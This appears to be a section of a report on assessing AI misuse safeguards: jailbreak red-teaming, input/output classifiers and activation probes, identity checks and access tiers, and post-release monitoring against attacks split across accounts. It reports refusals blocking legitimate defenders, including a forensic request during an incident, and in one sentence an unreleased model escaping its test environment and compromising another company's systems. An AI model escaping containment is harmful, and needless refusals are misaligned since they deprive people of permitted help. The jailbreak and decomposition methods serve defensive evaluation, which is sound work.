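OpenAI also ran a test that comes closer to measuring that time. Automated attackers could read Astra's replies and change their approach over several turns. Astra passed at a budget of n attempts only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. It again did better than earlier models, against attackers quite different from those in its training. An assessor can use a curve of this score against n to read off a separate result for each class of attacker.

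### How the filters work

Anthropic made the input filter in its 2025 system by training a language model further on examples based on a "constitution". This is a plain-language list of what to allow, such as explaining the properties of household chemicals, and what to block, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes sample requests and answers for each entry, and software translates and rewords them to add variety. To cover a new threat, the developer edits the list and retrains the filter.

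Filtering output is harder because users see the answer as the model writes it, and the service cannot take back what they have already read. After every token, the filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the service stops the text if the estimate passes a threshold.

Some harmful answers look innocent without the request. The 2026 system therefore uses an exchange filter, which checks the request first and then checks the answer together with the request, one batch of tokens at a time.

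A probe, or activation filter, works from the main model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes for each token. The probe multiplies each of these by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at that token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The developer finds w and b by training on labelled conversations. Because the main model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small language model.

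Two training details made a large difference. The researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens in a row, because one odd token can produce a high score by accident. They also gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored highest for harm. They had labels only for whole conversations, and harmful conversations often begin harmlessly, so weighting every token equally would have trained the probe to flag ordinary openings.

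In the final system, a probe checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange filter. For those conversations, the service blocks the answer if a weighted average of the two scores (55% probe, 45% exchange filter) is too high. The combination beats either filter alone, apparently because their mistakes overlap less than those of two text-reading filters.

OpenAI also uses two stages for all conversations with Astra, but its first stage applies a broader test, checking whether the conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity at all. If it does, a reasoning model compares the content with a list of threats and blocks what is high-risk. In higher-risk uses, activation filters can also pause an answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful. In any two-stage design like this, the first stage deserves special attention from testers because the second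 examines only what the first flags.

### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 and 2026

The 2025 bounty produced 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, but nine contained such answers to more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report covered more than five questions, and the best tester reached six by combining several reports.

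However, the system that withstood those attacks refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. The researchers then trained a more practical version for chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. This is the version that cut the attack success rate from 86% to under 5% on a fixed collection of attacks. It had faced only automated tests, not the human red team.

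Cunningham and colleagues later had human red-teamers test a practical system of the same design, covering CBRN weapons. After an average of 27 hours of work, the red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got the system to answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The earlier score of over 95% on fixed attacks had given little indication of this vulnerability.

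The 2026 paper compares this older design with three newer ones. Its main measure is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that get at least half the detail an unprotected model would give on more than five of the eight questions. Compute use is relative to the older design, which is set at 100.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Computing cost | Refusals on real traffic |
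|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the best-supported result. If the older filters added the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the newest would add less than 1%. False refusals are also rare. When Anthropic ran the system silently on a month of real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came from something other than the new architecture.

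The gain in robustness is less certain than it appears from the table. The last system's rate is based on a single vulnerability, and a standard 95% interval for one event in 198,000 queries extends to about 0.028 per thousand, which is above the older design's 0.0187. The campaigns also differed in their payments, some of their questions and the model behind the filters. These counts alone can't establish that the last system is stronger, though it probably is, since a filter that reads question and answer together has more information.

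Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system and found no universal jailbreak. But the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and it unlocked at least six of the eight questions. These filters would fail a requirement that every tester need more than 200 hours to unlock half of a question set. The whole stack might still pass if account bans slowed the tester down enough.

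### How long the UK institute needs

AISI has attacked the safeguards of many developers' models, so its measurements of how long they take to break are easier to compare than those from developers' own tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, describes this as a rise from about 10 minutes to 7 hours. AISI has still found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

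The most recent result is for hacking requests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the red team had got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The earlier seven-hour result was for biology, so the shorter time does not mean that progress has stopped. According to the talk, the team needed about five hours on a single model for a narrow category of biological requests and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. An assessor should therefore never use the time for one kind of harm to estimate the time for another.

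Developers also differ widely. The red team needed about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and about five hours for others'. The talk attributes the improvement to effort and investment, such as separate filters and extra training, rather than to more capable models. FAR.AI also found large differences when it measured the cost of a reliable jailbreak in dollars. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A lone novice can afford $300, but that figure doesn't account for the skill needed to spend it effectively.

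The six or seven hours AISI's team needed are not comparable with the 30 hours in Anthropic's bounty, because AISI's team consists of specialists with their own attack software, and most bounty hunters have neither the practice nor the tools. A novice working alone would probably take longer than the experts, perhaps much longer. But if an expert publishes a universal jailbreak, the novice only has to copy it, and protection then depends on how quickly the developer notices and repairs the flaw.

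### Bounties and automated attacks as continuing tests

New attacks keep appearing after release, so developers need to keep testing. AISI suggests using a bounty or continuous evaluation as an ongoing measure of risk. The meaning of a bounty's results depends on its terms. In 2025 Anthropic paid out as soon as an answer contained half the detail an unprotected model would give, so testers had little reason to go further. For later campaigns it raised the top reward to $35,000, with more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrow ones. If few reports arrive in a month, the safeguards may be strong or the testers may have lost interest. To tell which, the developer has to count active testers and their queries as well as their reports.

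Automated red-teaming is easier to repeat than human red-teaming. One measured part of OpenAI's campaign against Astra and its safeguards used about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computing time of the model under attack. OpenAI found additional jailbreaks that produced help with exploit development, and it added mitigations. GPU-hours do not convert into hours of human effort, so the assessor can't use them to check a requirement like the 200-hour one. Automated attacks can also mislead a developer who trains against them and then tests with them. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying on synthetic tests alone leads to overfitting, and they want regular human red-teaming as well.

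Real adversaries can also automate their attacks. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A test result measured in hours of human work may therefore overstate the protection against any group able to build or obtain such a tool.

Fixed sets are most useful for regression testing, which means replaying old attacks to check that they still fail. OpenAI did this for Astra and found no material regressions. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer produced qualifying exploits. OpenAI also keeps a rapid-response team on call around the clock and is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which would make reports from different bounties easier to compare.

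Some changes call for a new human test as well. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation filters separately for each model. When a developer replaces the model behind a service, it also replaces the activation filter, so a red team's results on the old model and filter are weak evidence about the new ones.

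## Testing identity checks and access tiers

The results of a filter test apply only to accounts that face the filter, and OpenAI and Anthropic both relax their safeguards for users they have vetted. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that, on an ordinary account, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, such as building chains of exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved users, completed 95.0%. An attacker who gains approved access hardly needs a jailbreak, so an assessor has to test the vetting as thoroughly as the filters.

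### Four questions about a user

A developer deciding whether to trust someone with a dangerous capability needs to find out four separate things. Strong evidence about one usually doesn't settle the others.

| Question | Common evidence | Who may pass anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a real person? | Phone number, payment card, live selfie | An attacker who pays a real person to register |
| Which person is it? | Government photo ID that matches the face | Someone with a good forgery |
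| Do they have a legitimate need? | Employer, certificates, past work | A professional with a harmful purpose |
| Is the current user the person the developer vetted? | Hardware security key, managed device | A thief with a stolen login, or a colleague who borrows the account |

The hospital's security engineer can pass all four checks. An attacker who steals the engineer's login doesn't have to pass the first three, because the developer ran those checks once, when the engineer applied. An attacker who works for a security firm passes the other three checks and may also pass the one about need, since the job is genuine. The assessor should therefore record a separate result for each check.

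### Grading proof of identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a scale for how firmly a check ties an account to a real person. The 2025 edition of its *Digital Identity Guidelines*, SP 800-63-4, defines three identity assurance levels (IALs):

- **IAL1.** Applicants may supply their own details, but the service checks these against credible records and takes some step to link them to the applicant. This mainly hinders mass registration under invented names.
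- **IAL2.** The service collects stronger evidence and checks more rigorously that it belongs to the applicant, for instance by comparing a face with the photo on a passport. It can do this remotely.
- **IAL3.** The applicant attends a supervised session on site, where a trained agent takes part and the service records a biometric such as a fingerprint.

An ordinary AI account that needs only an email address and a payment card would probably fall short of IAL1. The vetted programmes require more. Individuals who apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* need a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI's process includes government ID and KYC checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Both resemble IAL2. But a picture of a passport meets IAL2 only if someone validates the document and confirms that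 it belongs to the applicant, so the assessor should ask for the verification company's procedures and error rates.

NIST grades sign-in separately from identity checks, on a scale of authenticator assurance levels. The lowest level allows a password alone, the middle requires two factors, and the highest requires a phishing-resistant hardware key whose secret can't be copied. An assessor needs both grades. If an account combines an IAL2 identity check with only a password, anyone who learns the password can use the account under the verified person's identity.

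NIST designed its levels for services such as tax and benefits, where the main danger is impersonation. They are less informative about misuse, because a person with a genuine passport and a harmful plan can reach IAL3 as easily as anyone else. A high level does make that person easier to trace and prosecute, which deters some adversaries more than others. A lone novice who fears arrest before the attack may give up when the service asks for a passport. A state-backed team can get genuine documents from its own government, so even IAL3 may barely slow it down.

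### Releasing capabilities by category

Knowing who someone is doesn't settle which answers they should get. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes a way to connect the two:

1. The developer defines risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publishes the verification that each one requires.
2. When the model begins to answer, a classifier determines whether the output belongs to one of the categories.
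3. The system checks whether the user holds the matching verification. If not, it stops the answer.

Wybitul gives the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Students and vaccine researchers ask questions like this. An attacker could also ask it as one of several mundane questions that together replace a forbidden one, such as how to help a virus avoid the immune system. A filter that looks for harmful requests has little reason to block any of the mundane questions. Under Wybitul's scheme, a researcher at a recognised institution would get the answer, but an unverified user would not.

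The classifier's task is easier than an ordinary misuse filter's, because a program can determine from a text whether it contains advanced virology, but not what the person asking intends. The scheme therefore answers much of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about missing context, because the context comes from outside the conversation, where the user can't simply make it up.

Wybitul suggests starting with two categories. Everyday content would need no verification. Material beyond the basic textbooks in bioengineering, chemical synthesis and cybersecurity would need an institutional email address and confirmation from an authorised representative. Outside companies would do the checking. If the classifier rates an answer as high-risk with high confidence, an unverified user gets a refusal that explains which verification to obtain. In borderline cases, the model continues and the system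 keeps fuller logs for later review. Verified users get answers with logging in the background.

The paper contains no experiment, so an assessor has to test the assumptions behind the design. One assumption is that the dangerous steps fall inside the restricted categories. To test it, testers can break a harmful project into small questions and count how many the classifier assigns to a restricted category. They should count borderline questions separately, because the system answers those for anyone. If an attacker can complete the project using only everyday and borderline answers, the access check adds only a log.

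Another assumption is that adversaries can't easily get the credential. A large university gives email addresses to tens of thousands of people, so the check depends almost entirely on the representative who confirms the affiliation. Testers should find out who that is, what they check, and whether anyone removes the verification when a researcher leaves.

The weakest assumption is that a credential reveals something about its holder's purpose. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses the five biological cases in Anthropic's threat report, all of which involved scientists. Whatever those scientists intended, people in their position are the most likely to pass an affiliation check. If a programme admits 50,000 researchers and one in 10,000 would misuse the access, it admits five adversaries with laboratories and training. The check still excludes nearly all lone novices, who may be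 far more numerous, so its value depends on whether the model mainly helps novices or also gives experts substantial help.

Wybitul also proposes building the classifier into the model. A small module would learn only from examples in one field, such as virology, and the system would check the user's credentials whenever the module switched on. This might avoid relying on a weak filter to supervise a stronger model, but Wybitul offers it as a theory that still needs testing on large models.

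### OpenAI's and Anthropic's cyber programmes

OpenAI began its programme for vetted users as a pilot in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) justifies the programme by pointing out that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come before a repair or an attack. Individuals could verify their identity automatically, while a few organisations got more permissive models. In April, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

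In October, Anthropic replaced its single level of cyber access with three tiers. Vetting matters in this arrangement because Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic offers Fable to the public with safeguards that block or limit risky work, and Mythos to organisations that its cyber and life sciences programmes have vetted.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | Notable conditions |
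|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, such as malware analysis and incident response | For individuals: identity check, paid plan, hardware security key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development, with specialised cyber models | Stronger verification; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, including confirming that a flaw is real | Photo ID; organisations also give their registration details |
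| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Evidence of professional work; background checks; up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Joint review with the US government; up to 25 users |

An attacker with a stolen Blue account and a good collection of jailbreaks might get GPT-5.6 Sol to complete far more than 2% of advanced requests. In OpenAI's figures, Sol completed 2.0% with Blue access, barely more than the 1.5% without it, but these were plain requests, and an attacker would disguise them. OpenAI explained in its August announcement that Blue removes the system-level screening of cyber requests to Sol, which leaves the model's own refusals. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Sol refused only 59% of requests.

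How much more depends on which filters remain, and OpenAI's descriptions differ on this. According to OpenAI's help page for the programme, most existing safeguards still apply in Blue. An assessor can find out which filters remain by giving the red team an account in each tier and repeating the filter tests. Each combination of tier and model needs its own result. In September OpenAI expected to extend Astra's advanced cyber capabilities to Blue users after a first group of testers, but in November they were still reserved for Red, according to the help page. Tiers can also tighten safeguards. Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher-risk.

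Both companies keep some controls on vetted users. OpenAI lists monitoring, restrictions on approved uses and legal attestations, and it forbids customers from reselling access or building it into products for others. Relaxed safeguards stay off until someone switches them on for a particular user or project. Anthropic bans extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities at every tier. It generally requires data retention to look for misuse, but exempts some organisations. For those, an assessor should find out what replaces the missing logs.

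Anthropic asks for much more evidence of need in its offensive tiers. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. The firm's name must match the evidence, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. An impostor would need considerable preparation to assemble all this, which would be a serious obstacle for a novice but a modest one for a state with front companies.

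Other conditions rely on organisations' own statements that they use multi-factor authentication or have checked their staff's backgrounds. Unless Anthropic verifies these statements, an assessor should count them as legal promises rather than working controls.

Identity checks also answer the fourth question, who is using the account now, less reliably for organisations than for individuals. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user, with no default limit on the number of users, so one verified business can open the tier to employees whom Anthropic has never identified. The offensive tiers are stricter, because the customer may add only members of the team it named in the application.

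### Managed access for biology

Biology has similar schemes, but their criteria are less public. Life scientists apply to Anthropic through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, and approval for cyber work does not lift the biology safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic also told applicants for its rare disease research grants that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for an exemption. This ties the exemption to a particular project, which is better evidence of need than a job title.

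Legitimate need is harder to establish in biology than in cybersecurity. A penetration tester can show written permission from the system's owner, and a developer can check it. Nobody can give equivalent permission for the people a modified virus might infect. The nearest substitute is probably the institution's biosafety committee's approval of a specific experiment. A developer could ask to see that approval and compare it with the account's later requests.

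Laboratories also share access. Anthropic has a subscription plan for scientists in which it verifies a principal investigator, who can then add the lab's other researchers. If a developer lifts restrictions on biology in the same way, the protection depends on how carefully each investigator chooses members and removes those who leave. With the investigator's cooperation, an assessor can test this by adding a volunteer with no scientific record and noting whether anyone objects.

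Biological projects move more slowly, so a developer that discovers a false application after two weeks can often still alert the authorities in time.

### Running the test

Testing identity checks involves deceiving the developer's reviewers, so testers need written permission from the developer and any outside verification company. For Anthropic's Specialized Access, they would also need the US government's consent. Testers should use volunteers and companies set up for the purpose, never stolen documents. The reviewers shouldn't know which applications are tests.

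The test applicants should resemble the threat actor classes. To represent the lone novice, a tester applies in their own name with a thin story about their work. To represent the skilled individual, a tester with real qualifications gives a false purpose. A small company with a website, a registration and several employees can represent the criminal group. Testers can't convincingly imitate a state, so the assessor should normally assume that a state's false application succeeds.

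For each tier, the assessor estimates how much a banned user would have to pay for another account, how long it would take to get, and how long it would last. Price alone is not enough, because an account that costs $5 and lasts an hour is more expensive to rely on than one that costs $50 and lasts a month. The assessor can get market prices from threat intelligence firms without paying criminals.

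**Success of false applications.** Testers report the share of test applications that the developer approves, along with the number of attempts. Even thirty rejections in a row are compatible with a true approval rate of nearly 10%, at 95% confidence.

The rules on reapplying can matter more than the success rate of a single false application. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. If each false application had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, someone who applied weekly for six months would have a 74% chance of getting in. The real figure is probably lower because a reviewer may remember a suspicious applicant. The test should check whether that happens. In August 2026 OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals for Daybreak, so anyone who couldn't change identity had only one attempt.

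The test should also cover the enrolment software. OpenAI removed Blue access from some individual accounts after correcting a technical issue in its verification process, and asked affected users to verify again. The company had apparently approved people without completing the check as intended, which even an excellent document check wouldn't have prevented.

**Detection of linked accounts.** Testers might open fifty accounts in ten groups of five, with one person controlling each group, and then misuse one account in every group. If the developer bans the ten misused accounts and twelve of the other forty, it has found 30% of the links. The assessor should also count the honest users' accounts that the developer suspends by mistake, because students at one university may share a network and family members may share a payment card.

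**Time to revoke a stolen credential.** A volunteer with vetted access gives a login or key to a tester in another place, who starts using it. The assessor records when the developer notices and when the credential stops working. In half of the trials, the volunteer should report the theft at the start, because slow detection and slow response have different remedies. The assessor should also check whether revocation stops an AI agent that is already running.

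Expiry rules limit how long a stolen key can be used. Anthropic requires customers in its programme to replace API keys at least every seven days. If nobody noticed the theft, a key stolen at a random point in its life would keep working for three and a half days on average. Weekly replacement would have shortened the campaign in Anthropic's threat report in which criminals used a victim's AI credentials for about three weeks, but it wouldn't have stopped the break-in that took three hours. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys, even for Defense Access, and will require phishing-resistant sign-in.

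OpenAI has gone further for individuals, who must have a physical security key. The account settings that Daybreak requires also disable passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. The assessor can test whether any weaker method, including account recovery, still works. A hardware key makes it much harder to steal an account remotely, but it can't prevent the owner from lending the key or letting someone else use an unlocked computer.

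### What accounts cost and what well-funded actors achieve

Ordinary accounts are cheap. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers launched in December 2025, tracks the cost of phone-verifying a fake account on hundreds of online platforms. Over the year to July 2025, verification averaged about $0.26 with a US number and $4.93 with a Japanese one. Even the lone novice could afford hundreds of accounts at these prices, so the phone check mainly limits people who don't know where to buy a number. Other checks, such as payment cards, would add to the cost.

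Those figures don't apply to accounts that have passed a document check, much less to accounts in a vetted tier. An assessor needs a separate price for each level of verification. They should be suspicious of a general figure for "verified accounts", since sellers may mean anything from a confirmed phone number to a full identity check.

The best evidence about large-scale account fraud comes from distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of nearly 700 per account. One network of intermediaries ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with traffic from unrelated customers, which made those requests harder to detect.

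The companies wanted training data rather than weapons, and they had commercial budgets. But an attacker could use the same kind of network to split a harmful project across many accounts or to replace banned ones. The working assumption of hundreds of accounts for an organised criminal group therefore looks too low for ordinary access. An assessor should assume that any adversary who can rent such a network can use thousands.

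The case is much weaker evidence about vetted tiers. Distillers could get the volume they wanted from ordinary accounts, so they had less reason to attempt a harder check. An attacker who wants a permissive cyber model may need only one account and will put all their effort into getting it, so the number of fake accounts on a service is a poor guide to whether a fake security firm could pass a two-week review.

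### The burden on legitimate users

Restrictions also slow defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders face high refusal rates across frontier models. A writer for the security site AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help analyse a worm that targets Claude Code itself, and got a policy block with a link to the verification programme.

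*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes a more serious case. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, its usual cloud model refused the forensic request. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model with fewer restrictions, but the change delayed its response. Bianco argues that attackers avoid such refusals by choosing models like GLM-5.2 from the start, and advises security teams to keep an unrestricted model as a fallback.

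Access tiers are meant to reduce this problem, and a team that enrols before an incident may never notice it. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though Red Team reviews have been taking longer because of demand. Both waits are too long for a team that first applies during a break-in. Both companies also warn vetted users to expect some mistaken refusals, so an assessor should measure the waiting time and the refusal rate for legitimate work in each tier.

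Bianco's point about open models is strongest where those models are nearly as capable as the restricted one, because the restriction then slows defenders while keeping little from attackers. Attackers lose more from being kept out when the restricted model is far ahead, as Astra may be at finding unknown flaws. Assessors have to make this comparison for each capability and repeat it as open models improve.

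Identity checks and access tiers can also reduce users' privacy. Users may have to provide a passport and a photo of their face, and let the developer keep their conversations. For Mythos models, Anthropic retains data for 30 days by default. Wybitul would leave identity checks to outside companies that already do them, so the developer would need to receive only the result. Anthropic is also preparing a system that automatically monitors records in the customer's own infrastructure. This could satisfy a hospital or a bank, but it wasn't yet generally available in early December 2026. An assessor should test it separately once it is available, since human reviewers may see less than they do with ordinary logs.

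Wybitul also concedes that access controls create inequities. Independent researchers can't apply for Daybreak Red or Anthropic's Red Team Access, however skilled they are. Researchers outside the United States also risk losing access if a government intervenes. US export controls interrupted access to Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it, with the government's approval, for a set of US organisations. Restoring it for US organisations wasn't simply Anthropic's preference, since the company had previously extended a restricted programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

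OpenAI replies that clear criteria and automated identity checks let it avoid deciding arbitrarily who may defend themselves. The company considers making such decisions centrally neither practical nor appropriate, and wants to serve legitimate defenders "large and small". Objective criteria help an unknown researcher more than personal contacts would. They can still exclude people if the accepted documents come from only some countries or the accepted certificates cost more than a small team can afford. Anthropic's alternative route for small testing firms is a sensible compromise, at least for those that have been in business for a year.

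An assessor can measure how often the checks shut out genuine applicants by sending some through the same process as the false ones, then comparing their approval rates and waiting times by country, organisation size and document type. Developers can't get these figures from their own records alone, because the records don't show whether a rejected applicant was a defender or an impostor. The problem is worse where there is no right of appeal, because wrongly rejected applicants then have no formal way to show the mistake.

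## Testing monitoring and enforcement after release

An attacker who gets past vetting with a false application still has to ask for harmful help, usually more than once. After release, the developer can monitor for these requests and limit what the attacker can do next. An assessor needs to find out how often monitoring and enforcement work, how long they take, and how much help the attacker gets in the meantime.

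### From a logged conversation to a ban

The process has six steps, and an attacker can slip through at any of them.

1. Log. The service stores requests, answers and the actions of AI agents, along with the account and the time. Where a customer's data is not kept, the later steps have little to work with.
2. Score each conversation. Classifiers and language models estimate how likely it is to be harmful. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which mainly concerns violence, also lists blocklists and hash-matching, a way to recognise copies of known harmful files.
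3. Link. Software connects the conversations in one account, then looks for accounts that seem to belong to the same person or group, for example because they share a payment card or send very similar requests.
4. Rank. Reviewers can't read everything, so the system puts the likeliest and most dangerous cases first.
5. Act. At OpenAI, trained reviewers read the flagged conversation in context and then dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user. After a ban, the company may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. Users can appeal. If a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI tells the police.
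6. Feed the findings back into the filters. After studying the 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic updated its classifiers and extended its probes to cover behaviour typical of high-risk users.

A filter that blocks in real time must decide within seconds, usually from a single conversation. Later detection can use slower models, weeks of history and human judgement, but the assessor should credit it only with preventing harm that would have occurred after the developer acted. It will therefore usually earn more credit against slow biological projects than against fast break-ins.

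During long agent tasks, a monitor can intervene while the model is still working. OpenAI runs one alongside Astra that can pause or end a task partway. It checks for unauthorised actions by the model rather than misuse by users, but a misuse monitor could work in the same way. OpenAI warns that harmful actions can still happen before the monitor intervenes.

### Nine real alarms among ten thousand

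Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and one in a million is harmful. Its monitor detects 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

- Real alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, reviewing a day's alarms takes about 830 hours, which is full-time work for more than 100 people. Each of them would see a real case about once every twelve working days, and few people stay alert under those conditions.

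Improving detection to 100% would catch one more real case a day, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 9,000 false alarms a day. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in a million. An assessor should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate first, although developers more often advertise the detection rate.

No single classifier is likely to manage that, so developers add further checks. If a second check keeps 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, reviewers get about eight real cases among 100 false ones. Reviewing them takes nine hours, and the system still detects 81% of harmful conversations. But the second check reads the same text as the first, so it may well make the same mistake about a virologist's conversation. The assessor should measure the second check on conversations that the first has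 flagged, because its error rate will look much better on ordinary traffic.

### Tasks split into harmless requests

Some misuse can't be seen in any single conversation. In what researchers call a decomposition attack, someone splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. For example, someone stealing patient records from a hospital might ask a model to list the software on a server, explain an error message and write a script that copies a folder every night. An engineer might reasonably make the same requests.

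A fair test of attacks that split up a task needs tasks that a strong model refuses and a weak model can't do, since otherwise the attacker has no reason to split them. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, had GPT-4.1 turn existing test questions into 4,800 more dangerous ones. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, Claude models refused it and weak models usually got it wrong. This left fifty biology questions and some on cybersecurity. Asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly, because it refused nearly all of them. When a weak model split the questions, asked GPT-5 the parts and combined the replies, it got 50.6% right.

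The researchers then tested whether a monitor could tell these fragments from fragments of acceptable questions. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A standard safety filter scored 0.60, and training it on examples of the same attack raised this to 0.76. Reading up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts together, rather than single prompts, helped a larger model more, raising its AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. Every detector they tried became less precise when the attacker's history also contained many harmless requests, as most real histories do.

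That approach requires all the fragments to come from one user the service can identify. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studied cyberattacks spread over many accounts. A weaker model planned each attack and gave narrow jobs to separate GPT-5.2 sessions, none of which received the overall goal. In an ordinary agent set-up, the weaker model could solve none of the chosen security exercises, but this arrangement solved 37% to 40% of them. A monitor that read one session at a time caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack.

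Their defence scores each new conversation and groups it with similar ones from any account. When a group's accumulated suspicion is high enough, a language model reads its most suspicious conversations together and assesses whether they belong to one attack. This adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. To test the defence, the researchers hid attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any of its requests.

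| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Reading across accounts clearly helps, and it also caught attacks about 30% earlier. But the benefit shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a real service may have a million harmless conversations for each harmful one. At 10 million conversations a day, an error rate of 1.47% would mean 147,000 false alarms. A monitor like this could help decide which accounts to examine more closely, but it could not be trusted to block or ban people by itself.

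A high detection rate also doesn't mean that the alarms came at a useful time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 agent transcripts and marked a "harm window" in the harmful ones, which runs from when the agent first commits to something harmful until it carries out the attacker's goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so the first alarm is timely only if it comes from message 25 through message 68. With false alarms limited to 10% of harmless transcripts, most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of the harmful split tasks, but their first alarm fell inside the window in only 14% to 50%.

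Nearly all the mistimed alarms were early. Early alarms are much better than late ones for preventing misuse, so the low scores exaggerate the problem somewhat. But many early alarms concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and a reviewer who opens the case then may find nothing that justifies a ban. The monitors also flagged many conversations in which the model went on to refuse. Pramod and colleagues count those alarms as errors when the agent never acted on the harmful request. An enforcement team might still want them, since somebody who keeps asking for help with an attack is worth watching even if the model keeps refusing. A single AI model wrote all the completions in the transcripts, so the figures may not apply to real users.

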